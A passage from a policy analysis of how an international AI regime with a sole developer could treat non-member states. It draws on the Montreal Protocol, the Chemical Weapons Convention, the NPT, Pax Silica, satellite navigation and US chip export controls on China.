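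Another remedy is a rule that existing members also get any improvement offered to a newcomer. With 50 members, the regime would have to give out an extra 153 in all to offer one hesitant state an extra 3. Governments would see that the regime was unlikely to make such an offer, so they would have little reason to hold out for one.

The same rule would hinder the deal that matters most for safety. The state with the advanced programme needed only another 2 to join, but under the rule the regime would have to give up 102 to grant it. The regime could allow an exception by paying states for the computing facilities they close. Members with nothing to close would then have no claim to the same payment. But other governments might start programmes to be paid to stop them, so the treaty would have to count only facilities that existed before negotiations began.

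## What earlier treaties that favoured members achieved

The treaties on ozone-depleting chemicals, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons all restrict trade with countries that stay out, and nearly every country belongs to all three. That high membership is not strong evidence that exclusion works, since countries also joined because of money, cheap substitutes or pressure from an ally, or because they had never wanted what the treaty forbade.

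### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. A country that stayed out would still benefit from the repaired ozone layer, so the negotiators faced the free-riding problem that Barrett modelled.

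Article 4 gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-parties. The amended text, in UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme), requires members to:

- ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from 1990
- ban exports of them to non-parties from 1993
- draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, and stop importing those from non-parties too
- discourage exports of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and give no new subsidies, credit or insurance to exports that would help a non-party produce them

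A country outside the Protocol would therefore struggle to buy CFCs or a factory to make them. Its refrigerator companies would also lose their customers in member countries. The article combined measures similar to MIRI's chip controls and the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose.

The Montreal Protocol's original export ban applied only to developing countries that had joined, as UNEP's copy of the 1987 wording shows. Richer members faced an accounting rule instead. The Protocol limits each country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a country could no longer subtract its exports to non-members. Suppose a country with a limit of 100 tonnes made 120 and exported 20. If the buyer was a member, the exporter's consumption was 100, within its limit. If the buyer was a non-member, its consumption was 120, over the limit. The OECD's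 *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the rule was meant to make exporters persuade their customers to join. An amendment later extended the export ban to every member.

Members also considered banning imports of goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a clean circuit board looks the same whatever solvent the factory used. An import ban on goods made with unapproved AI would face the same difficulty, because software written with an unapproved model may look like any other software.

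The Protocol's exemptions are unusually generous to outsiders. Members could keep trading with a non-party if it supplied data showing that it fully complied with the controls and they agreed at a meeting that it did. They used this exemption for Colombia in 1992 and later for countries that had not ratified particular amendments, including Tajikistan, Kenya and Haiti, according to UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol*. The limits on technology exports did not apply to equipment for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals. The list of banned products left out medical aerosols, so members could still buy asthma inhalers from an outside country.

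Developing countries that joined the Montreal Protocol got more time and money. If they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year, they could meet each commitment ten years later than richer members. Richer members could produce up to 15 per cent above their own limits to supply them, which gave poorer countries less reason to build new CFC factories. In 1990 members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay developing members' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Its initial three-year budget was $160 million, with a further $80 million if China and India joined.

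Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew quickly. It started with 46 countries, including all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified it, and in 2009 it became universal.

Some countries probably joined partly because of the trade restrictions. South Korea, which exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, is the usual example. It joined in 1992, before the import ban on listed products took effect. China and India had large domestic markets and made CFCs themselves, so the restrictions threatened them less. They stayed out in 1987 and joined in 1991 and 1992, after they were promised money. But the export ban was also approaching by then, so the dates alone don't establish whether the money or the ban mattered more.

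Joining also became cheaper than companies had predicted. In 1987 American industry had more than $128 billion of installed equipment that used CFCs, and companies argued that no acceptable substitutes existed. Case studies cited by the OECD found that many American industries later eliminated CFCs faster or at lower cost than predicted. A country deciding whether to join in 1995 faced a stricter trade ban if it stayed out than it would have in 1989, but it also had better and cheaper alternatives to CFCs. Because the penalty grew as costs fell, membership figures cannot separate their effects on countries' decisions to join.

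*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) comes closer to a statistical test. It studies how quickly countries ratified the Protocol's first four amendments, allowing for region and income group. Each additional regional trade agreement was associated with a 36 per cent higher rate of ratification for the earliest amendment, and a 5 to 14 per cent higher rate for the other three.

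Some of the trade agreements contained clauses about ozone-depleting chemicals or the Protocol itself, but the clauses had no clear additional effect in these models. In a second set of models, which allowed for lasting differences between countries, each clause was associated with a ratification rate 23 to 181 per cent higher. The second set may exaggerate the connection, because trade agreements accumulate over time and ratification always comes at the end of a country's wait. Neither set tests the ban on trade with non-parties. At most, the results suggest that countries with more to gain from trade accept environmental commitments sooner.

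### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons and admit inspectors. Many chemicals that could become weapons also have ordinary uses, so the negotiators could not ban trade in all of them. They put the chemicals into three schedules, with different rules for selling to states that have not joined.

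| Schedule | Example | Ordinary use | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none | Banned from the start |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Textile dyeing | Banned from 29 April 2000; with a certificate before that |
| 3 | Triethanolamine | Cosmetics and cement | Allowed with a certificate |

The buyer's government has to certify that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or resell them to another country. The certificate also gives the quantities, the intended uses and the names and addresses of the users. This makes access conditional on a promise and some information. The condition is weak because an outside government does not have to let the convention's inspectors check what it has certified.

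Rautenbach and Kumar note in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that the Schedule 2 ban also exempts some products that contain the chemicals in low concentrations, and consumer goods packaged for personal use. An outside country can therefore lose its supply of an industrial chemical but still import ink or detergent made with it. The convention also required members to consider after five years whether sales of Schedule 3 chemicals needed more controls, but members have not banned these sales.

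The convention now has 193 parties. Rautenbach and Kumar, who wrote for the organisation that implements it, say that the trade measures have helped to promote universal membership. They give no evidence for this, and the timing casts some doubt on it. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), the Indian law that implements the convention, refers to 130 original signatories. These states signed in 1993, seven years before the ban on Schedule 2 sales took effect. They may have anticipated the ban, but most had no chemical weapons and gave up little by signing.

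The United States offers better evidence that trade mattered. American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve the convention, and their trade association warned that staying out could cost them about $600 million a year in sales. The United States ratified four days before the convention entered into force. But it had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the threat to exports pushed it towards something it was largely willing to do.

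Syria did have weapons it wanted to keep. It joined in 2013, 13 years after the ban on Schedule 2 sales took effect, under a deal that Russia helped to arrange. A sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and the United States had threatened air strikes. The threat of force got Syria to join when the trade ban had not, but its government continued to use chemical weapons afterwards, and inspectors found gaps in its declarations.

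Egypt and North Korea remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Egypt has long linked its position to Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Access to chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which the convention bars members from exporting to non-members, was unlikely to settle that dispute.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

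The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the closest of the three treaties to a bargain over a powerful technology. Five countries could keep nuclear weapons, and all other members promised never to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Many countries thought the bargain unfair. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

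For its first two decades, the treaty gave outside states easier terms than members in one important respect. A member without nuclear weapons had to open all its nuclear material to safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the IAEA. Article III also allowed members to sell to outside states if safeguards applied to the material concerned (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A committee of suppliers interpreted this as requiring safeguards only on what they sold, not on everything the buyer had (United Nations, 2005). An outside state could therefore buy an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one alongside it.

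India exposed the weakness of the existing controls in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on voluntary export guidelines. In 1992 the group called for safeguards on all of a buyer's current and future nuclear activities. The following year it made these safeguards a condition for significant new supplies to any state that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear power, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members could make exceptions only in rare cases, such as when an existing plant needed supplies to operate safely.

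This stricter condition came too late to explain most of the treaty's membership. About 140 countries had joined by 1990, compared with 189 in 2008. Many of the later members were new countries, such as the former Soviet republics, which could not have joined earlier. The promise of assistance under Article IV was in the treaty from the start and may have attracted some of the early members, but American and Soviet pressure also led some to join.

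Several countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when they had both trade and security reasons to do so. South Korea ratified it in 1975, while it was trying to buy a Canadian reactor and relied on American troops for its defence. Ukraine joined in 1994 as part of a settlement that also included security assurances, money and fuel for its power stations. Argentina, which had sharply criticised the treaty, joined in 1995, and Brazil followed in 1998. Both had faced tighter nuclear export controls, but they had also replaced military governments and agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. None of these cases shows what nuclear trade would have achieved alone.

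The statistical work mostly tests whether the NPT reduced proliferation, which it could have done without nuclear trade being the reason states joined. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports on 13 quantitative studies. Six found that the NPT was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Even the six positive results are hard to interpret, because countries with no interest in nuclear weapons were probably the most willing to join. If so, members would have built fewer weapons than non-members even if the treaty had changed no country's decision.

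The IAEA also helps countries outside the NPT. The agency is older than the treaty and has its own membership, which includes India, Israel and Pakistan. Its statute forbids it to make its help subject to political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the statute. In Pakistan, it has supported cancer treatment and the breeding of better crops. The NPT became almost universal even though outsiders could get this help. It might have grown faster if they couldn't, but there is no sign that medical and agricultural aid to non-members ruined its appeal. That supports the earlier argument that an AI regime could offer outsiders a humanitarian minimum without losing many members.

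### India's waiver

India stayed outside the NPT for decades despite restrictions on its nuclear trade. By the mid-2000s the restrictions had left it short of uranium, and many of its reactors were running well below capacity. But it had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and would not give them up for fuel.

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to let its members trade with India's civilian nuclear programme. According to *India NSG Exemption* (2008), India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection. Under its separation plan, 14 of its 22 power reactors would come under safeguards. India had also promised to tighten its export controls, not to pass on technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and to continue its halt to nuclear testing.

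The suppliers opened nuclear trade to India without getting it to join the NPT, but in exchange they got inspectors into reactors that would otherwise have remained closed to them. India's prime minister called the decision the end of the "technology denial regime", according to Outlook India's *Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*. India would get this trade and keep its nuclear weapons, an option the treaty's non-nuclear members had given up.

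Critics objected to this. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said that the waiver violated the NPT's rules and that the United States had put heavy pressure on six governments that opposed it. The Arms Control Association expected Pakistan to respond and the South Asian arms race to intensify. Yet no member has left the NPT over the waiver, and North Korea, which withdrew in 2003, is still the only country to have left. A privilege for one outsider may seem unfair without making membership worthless, especially when members have little wish to build nuclear weapons themselves. It could still encourage other determined outsiders to hold out for similar terms.

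The waiver also left the rules for later candidates unclear. India wanted to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Carnegie Endowment (2016) argued that the group needed a policy on candidates outside the NPT. If India got in, it would help decide the terms on which suppliers could trade with other outsiders. China has opposed admitting India without agreed criteria for such candidates.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also had trouble getting its own members to follow its guidelines. Russia sold India reactor fuel in 2001 by claiming a safety exception, over the objections of most other members. China joined the group in 2004 and later built two more reactors in Pakistan, saying that an earlier agreement covered them. Both sales fit the earlier prediction that individual members would be tempted to undercut the group. Members of an AI regime that relied on voluntary guidelines would likely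 claim similar exceptions.

### Pax Silica and American AI exports

Pax Silica is a current attempt to build a club around AI, though it is much looser than any of these treaties. The United States launched it in December 2025 to coordinate the supply of minerals, energy, chips and computing. It does not limit AI training or create a sole developer. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at the launch and 25 had signed by August 2026.

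The United States appears to have sought members for Pax Silica mainly for what they could contribute, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have energy and money. A poor country with no minerals or chip factories has little to offer such a group. The members still depend on outsiders, though. Taiwan takes part without having signed, and the Atlantic Council thinks Australia and India could not supply enough critical minerals by themselves.

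So far, the benefits of joining Pax Silica are modest. Signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. The National (2026) reports that the club's organiser has also announced Pax Pass, a service for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. Pax Silica does not itself ban sales to non-members, but the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and some other countries under separate rules.

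A related American programme aims to export AI as a package, from chips and data centres to models and applications. This should make American systems easier to buy, but the Atlantic Council found that foreign companies appeared unable to join the consortia that offer the packages. A partner country could therefore buy American AI without its own companies helping to supply it, which makes membership less attractive to a government that wants its own AI industry.

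American policy was earlier closer to exclusion. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a three-tier licensing system for AI chips, which put India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in the second tier. They objected to staying at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration withdrew the system, and all three countries later joined Pax Silica. In this case, therefore, the United States changed its policy more clearly than the countries it had restricted.

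Some outsiders have joined Pax Silica. Earlier in 2026, the Netherlands declined to sign despite American requests. By June it was a member, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). The EU, Germany and Greece joined that month. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives more secure supply chains and opportunities for European business as reasons. The Netherlands may have wanted the same things, or better relations with Washington. Signing did not require it to close a laboratory or admit an inspector.

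In June, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement would have changed policy if any country repealed a law because of it, but some probably preferred light regulation already. This club also offered countries supply chains and American products in return for a promise to regulate lightly, whereas a regime built around a sole developer would have to ask them for much stricter controls.

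An inner circle of states may now be forming. In November 2026 ten countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind AI, which they call "super intelligence". In the text published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories define what they want to protect and say they will set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, including one on supply chains and one on security. The declaration sets no penalty for staying outside, but a shared definition of sensitive technology would be a natural starting point for such a penalty.

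### What would carry over to AI

An AI regime that began with the countries that make advanced chips could borrow the Montreal Protocol's accounting rule. Each member would have an allowance of AI chips. Chips sold to another member would count against the buyer's allowance, while chips sold to an outside state would count against the seller's. Exporters would then have a reason to persuade outside customers to join.

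The Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply would also be useful. It resembles Forethought's status of good standing, and it would suit Taiwan. But compliance would be harder to verify for AI. The Montreal Protocol's members could accept a country's CFC figures because they could compare them with its trade records. Members of an AI regime might not notice a training run spread across several data centres, so they would have to ask for inspections.

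Chemical weapons negotiators placed tighter restrictions on more dangerous chemicals and gave non-parties three years' notice of the ban on Schedule 2 chemicals. An AI regime could do the same by banning shipments of chipmaking equipment immediately, banning large chip shipments after a delay and requiring certificates for small ones. The notice for chips would have to be short, since a country could use it to stockpile enough chips to last for years.

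The ozone treaty's ten-year delay for developing countries would only partly work in an AI regime. The delay was fairly safe for ozone because the countries that qualified used little of the chemicals. An AI regime could similarly let a poor member delay its financial contributions or new domestic laws, but it could not let a country with advanced laboratories keep training new models for ten years, even if that country was poor.

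Cheap substitutes will be harder to provide for AI than they were for coolants. A refrigerator works with a different coolant, which a country could buy from several companies or learn to make. The substitute for a national AI programme would be access to the sole developer's models. These might be better than anything the country could build, but they would come from a single supplier that it did not control. A fund modelled on the Multilateral Fund would compensate the country for closing its laboratories, but the country would still depend on that supplier.

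A few absent countries also matter more in some treaties than in others. If a small country had stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone layer would still have recovered. Almost every country belongs to the NPT, but India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons outside it. In terms of the joining condition, the programme was worth more to these four countries than the access gap. An AI regime could fail in the same way.

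The treaties also withheld a narrower range of things than full exclusion would, and they did not cut outside countries off from medicines in general. Their records can support limits on chips, and perhaps an import ban on some AI products, but they don't show whether governments would join a regime to get its medicines.

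## Does access replace or feed an outside state's own AI programme?

A state that stays outside the regime can still try to build advanced AI. The value of such a programme was fixed in the joining condition, but the regime's terms could raise or lower it.

### Two opposite effects

Suppose an outside state's programme produces results worth 12 a year and costs 8, for a net gain of 4. If the regime sells the state cheap services that provide 7 of the 12, the programme adds only 5, which is less than it costs, so the government has a reason to close it. If the regime instead sells chips that cut the programme's cost from 8 to 3, the net gain rises to 9 and the government has a reason to expand it.

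Refusing access can also either end a state's own programme or help sustain it. Without foreign chips, the same programme might cost 14 and produce only 12, so it would no longer be worth running. But a ban also removes foreign competition, so local firms win customers who would otherwise have bought a better foreign product. It also makes subsidies easier for politicians to justify, because they can present them as a defence of national independence. If those gains are worth 5, the programme produces 17 at a cost of 14 and is still worth running.

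The terms that bring in the most states may therefore do little to restrain those that stay out. In the earlier examples, membership was worth 7 after costs and the free minimum was worth 2. Suppose the regime can also sell services worth another 7 to the buyer after subtracting the price, and that a state that buys them no longer needs its own programme.

| Outside state | If the regime refuses to sell | If the regime sells |
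|---|---|---|
| No programme | Joins (7 against 2) | Stays out (9 against 7) |
| Programme worth 6 | Stays out and keeps the programme (8 against 7) | Stays out and closes the programme (9 against 8) |

If the regime sells access, a programme that would otherwise keep running outside it closes, but the regime loses a harmless member that would have joined had it refused to sell. It could try to get both the closure and the member by selling only to states that had closed a programme, but that would give other governments a reason to start one.

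### Sharing knowledge to stop a race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between two states, a leader and a laggard. In each round, a state chooses whether to fund AI research. Research may produce a discovery, but may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery leads to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains in every later round, and the loser incurs a loss. After each round, the more advanced state can share some of its knowledge with the other.

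Knowledge that both states have is worth half as much to the leader as knowledge that only the leader has. Suppose each discovery is worth 0.9 a round, and the leader has made five while the laggard has three. The leader earns 0.45 from each of the three they share and 0.9 from each of its other two, or 3.15 in all. The laggard earns 1.35. The leader then makes a sixth discovery. It will earn 4.05 a round if it shares nothing more, or 3.60 if it hands over one of its older discoveries, which would raise the laggard's earnings to 1.80.

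The leader therefore gives up 0.45 a round by sharing. In return, the laggard stops its research, so the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first and no longer suffers from the laggard's accidents. The laggard loses its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing, unless one is too far behind and gives up.

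Whether the deal holds depends on how far apart the states are. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to try to win. At three or more, the leader sees too little threat to make a deal worthwhile. The example sets the harm from losing the race at 4 per round. If the harm is only 1, the leader will not share at any gap.

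Whether states keep racing also depends on the size of AI's everyday benefits. If the benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop, sometimes without being offered anything. If they are very large, both states keep racing however big the gap is.

Paying the laggard money sometimes fails where sharing knowledge works. A laggard that receives only money learns nothing, so the leader pulls further ahead and eventually has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard could still resume the race if the leader cheated. In this model, a cautious state therefore has a further reason to suspend its programme rather than dismantle it.

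Stafford and Trager mention API access as another form of payment but do not model it. Access would probably work more like money, since the outside state would use the models without learning how to build them. Members would be safer, but the outside state would have more reason to worry about what happens once it can no longer catch up.

In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. The deal can still work if the breakthrough is probably a long way off or if failures are likely or costly, because the laggard then has too little to gain from secret research. In other cases the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, shares nothing.

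A lagging state that stops its own AI programme in exchange for knowledge does so because the leader would otherwise withdraw that knowledge. Knowledge given unconditionally would mainly help the state catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Giving such a state knowledge without requiring restraint could therefore lead it to use a risky technology that it would otherwise not have used.

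Stafford and Trager cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example of the bargain they describe. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a treaty that only restricted the spread of weapons. They added the promise of civil nuclear help after other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. Dane Swango, a historian of the treaty, disputes that it was such a trade, since the United States also helped some countries that did not join. Even if the promise helped persuade countries to join, the help might have made weapons easier to build.

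### What civil nuclear help did to weapons programmes

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

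A government that already wanted a bomb might have sought more civil help, which would produce the same pattern. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined this problem with data on aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They tracked countries yearly from 1972 to 2000 and separated nuclear fuel cycle projects, such as finding uranium or running a reactor, from work in medicine, farming and industry.

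For an average country, an increase from 0.7 to 4.1 active nuclear fuel-cycle projects raised the predicted chance of having a nuclear weapons programme in a given year from 0.14 to 0.75 per cent. For a country like Iran in 2000, the same increase added 12 percentage points. Countries with weapons programmes took part in many more fuel-cycle projects than other countries, but slightly fewer medical and industrial projects.

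Fuel-cycle aid was also associated with weapons programmes that began three years later, although this result was statistically weak. Brown and Kaplow think that aid probably encourages some programmes and that states with existing programmes probably seek it out. After they accounted for the agency's aid, bilateral agreements no longer had a significant effect. That conflicts with Fuhrmann's result, but his data start two decades earlier.

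The agency spent less than 6 per cent of its project budget on the fuel cycle in 2010. A supplier could therefore drop the kind of help most closely linked to weapons and still provide nearly all of its aid.

By contrast, few countries that started nuclear power programmes went on to pursue weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) lists 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that did pursue them from 1954 onwards, only five had started a power programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

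Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a country better able to build nuclear weapons. But it also attracts inspectors and intelligence agencies, and it usually depends on foreign suppliers. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations and only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that started a weapons programme could lose its fuel and, with it, some of its electricity.

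A country without a nuclear power programme could be harder to watch. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought progress towards a weapon would depend on a large imported reactor. Iraq instead acquired uranium enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a basic nuclear weapon. An AI regime that sold nothing to an outside state could similarly miss that state's progress, especially if it judged progress mainly by the foreign equipment the state bought.

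Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller, arguing that civil cooperation can often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. They disagree partly because the two studies count different things. Training and uranium projects give a country skills and materials it can keep, whereas a power station needs fuel every few years. The nearest equivalent in AI is the difference between teaching engineers to train large models and letting them rent one.

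Dependence also affects how well a threat works. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied countries from 1950 to 2000 and a separate set of American sanctions cases. He concludes that since the late 1970s, sanctions have discouraged countries that relied heavily on the United States from starting weapons programmes, but have not stopped programmes already under way. The countries that started programmes anyway were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so sanctions look ineffective when judged only by the cases where the United States imposed them.

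An AI regime might therefore do better to offer a state access before it has a programme, and to make clear that starting one would end that access. Selling to a state that already has an advanced programme would give the regime less influence. A state would also have to believe that restraint would keep it supplied. The American think tank CNAS (2019) warned that the United States had made future threats of sanctions less useful by punishing Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes.

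### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

Satellite navigation shows what can happen when access is free. Anyone with a receiver can use the civilian signal of GPS, the American system. Most countries have never built their own system, but the European Union built Galileo and China built BeiDou. A lower price could not have prevented this, since GPS was already free for them.

When the European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, it argued that Europe should not rely on a foreign system for something so important. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until May 2000, and the American military still controlled the system afterwards. The Commission also wanted European companies to have a larger share of the market for satellites, receivers and services.

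Fear of being cut off from GPS did not make Europe build Galileo quickly. A plan to raise much of the money from private companies collapsed in 2007, and the first services began only in December 2016. By then, Europeans had used the more accurate GPS signal for over 16 years. Industrial policy was probably an important reason for building Galileo, although a government may also want protection against a cut-off that has never happened.

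China had a stronger military motive. Chinese engineers suggested a satellite navigation system in the 1980s, and China approved the first BeiDou system in 1994. Popular accounts trace BeiDou to 1996, when GPS reportedly failed during Chinese missile tests near Taiwan. The incident may have added urgency to the existing project. China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, but Europe limited its role, and in 2020 China completed its own global system.

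Japan trusts the United States more and depends on it for defence. It first built satellites that mainly improve GPS over Japan rather than fully replace it. This suggests that, under an AI regime, cheap access might satisfy most outside states but not a large one that wants AI for its armed forces. Such a state would want a guarantee that members could not switch the service off, which a sole developer would find hard to give.

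### Chip controls and China

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. China already wanted independence in chips and had been subsidising its chip industry through a large national fund since 2014. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

Estimates of the result vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to roughly double output of its main AI chip to about 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Some of Huawei's chips contained parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for intermediaries, so total output overstates what Chinese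 factories could make alone. Nvidia was selling millions of AI chips a year, most of them faster than Huawei's.

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He had a commercial interest in saying so, because Nvidia wanted to sell more chips in China. Still, the fall fits the argument that a ban creates a protected market, while the low output figures fit the argument that denial slows a programme down. Both can be true, because a local industry can grow quickly and still supply much less than its customers would have imported.

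Chinese models have also done better than the chip shortage alone might suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, the model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. That is relatively little hardware for a model of its quality, which supports Belfield's warning that denial encourages methods that use fewer chips. But the H800 was a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China and could legally sell there until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company was short of advanced chips, not money. V3 is therefore better evidence of what engineers can do with limited access than of what they could do with none.

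*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the chip controls, but a seven-month lead is too small for a regime to rely on chip denial alone to keep a large, determined outside state far behind.

Ending a ban may not undo its effects. In 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume selling the H20, another weakened chip, to China, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Once a government has started to build a domestic industry to replace a foreign product, it may protect that industry even when the product is available again. A regime that began with exclusion and planned to offer generous terms later could face the same problem.

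### Why other governments fund their own models

Many governments with access to American AI have paid for national models anyway. India approved a national AI programme in March 2024, ten months before the Biden administration placed the country in the second tier for chip exports. South Korea was in the first tier, which faced few restrictions, and in 2025 its government chose five teams to develop national models. Swiss universities released a downloadable model, Apertus, the same year.

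These governments and universities could all buy access to leading American models when they began, so a refusal to sell cannot have been the cause. Worry about a future refusal may have contributed, along with the wish to support local companies and languages. These motives are difficult to tell apart, because a minister who wants to subsidise an industry has good reason to cite foreign dependence. A government that started funding a model only after losing access to a foreign one would be much better evidence that restrictions lead to national programmes.

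The same cases show how access to chips can feed such programmes. The Swiss trained Apertus on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. Such projects need not be dangerous, since a model that works well in Swiss German can be useful without being close to the most advanced systems. But a regime that sold chips for them would have to check that the projects stayed within its limits.

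### When an outside state catches up

An outside programme could also cause members to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that China and the NATO countries have accepted a limit on the computing power used to train a model, but that some weaker states with enough ability to matter have not signed. The paper describes it as more likely that every state able to host advanced AI would join, but uses the less favourable case to test its proposal.

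In the paper's main example of a reason to withdraw, a state that had been well behind obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building the data centre. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so the paper recommends letting members leave with four months' notice to give them time to respond. This is short for a treaty, as only about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period.

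The recommendation assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outside state's purchases of computing power. If no outside state had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI, the paper would not recommend a withdrawal clause. The success of chip controls would therefore affect the members' own obligations. A shipment that helped an outsider catch up could give China or the United States a reason to leave, and the treaty might not survive if either left.

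Under a sole developer, a member that withdrew would also lack its own laboratories, because it would have closed them. Four months might be enough to build a data centre but not to recruit researchers and train a competitive model. Members might therefore want to keep some capacity in reserve, which would weaken the monopoly, or insist on much stricter limits on what outside states could buy.

### Chips, remote use and finished products

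Chips are the benefit most likely to feed an outside programme. They soon become obsolete, but a state may need them for only a few months to train a model that it can then keep. The evidence on fuel-cycle aid somewhat supports MIRI's presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties.

Rented computing is easier to supervise, but how much the customer's engineers learn from it depends on the work they do. A government that rented computers to run hospital software would learn little about building advanced models. It would learn more if it used them to train even small models, and some of the staff could later move to a larger project at home.

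Access to a finished model is a better replacement for a programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues note an argument for letting people use advanced AI only through an API. The outside state would then need continuing access, much as a power station needs fuel, so the threat of losing it would give the monopoly some leverage.

A strong model can help an outside state's engineers write the code for their own AI programme. The regime could forbid this use, but a request to make a program run faster may look the same whether it comes from a bank or a rival laboratory. It could offer outside states weaker models that are less useful for AI research, but these would also be less likely to persuade a government to close its programme.

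Armed forces would be the least willing to rely on remote access, because a provider might be able to read their requests and could cut them off during a crisis. A government might therefore give up its civilian AI projects and keep a smaller military one. Spending on its AI programme would fall, but the military work, which worries the monopoly's members most, would continue.

Finished products such as medicines and flood forecasts do little to feed a state's own AI programme, and they replace only the small part of it meant to produce those things. A state that wants advanced AI to protect its borders will not abandon its AI programme because it can buy a new malaria vaccine.

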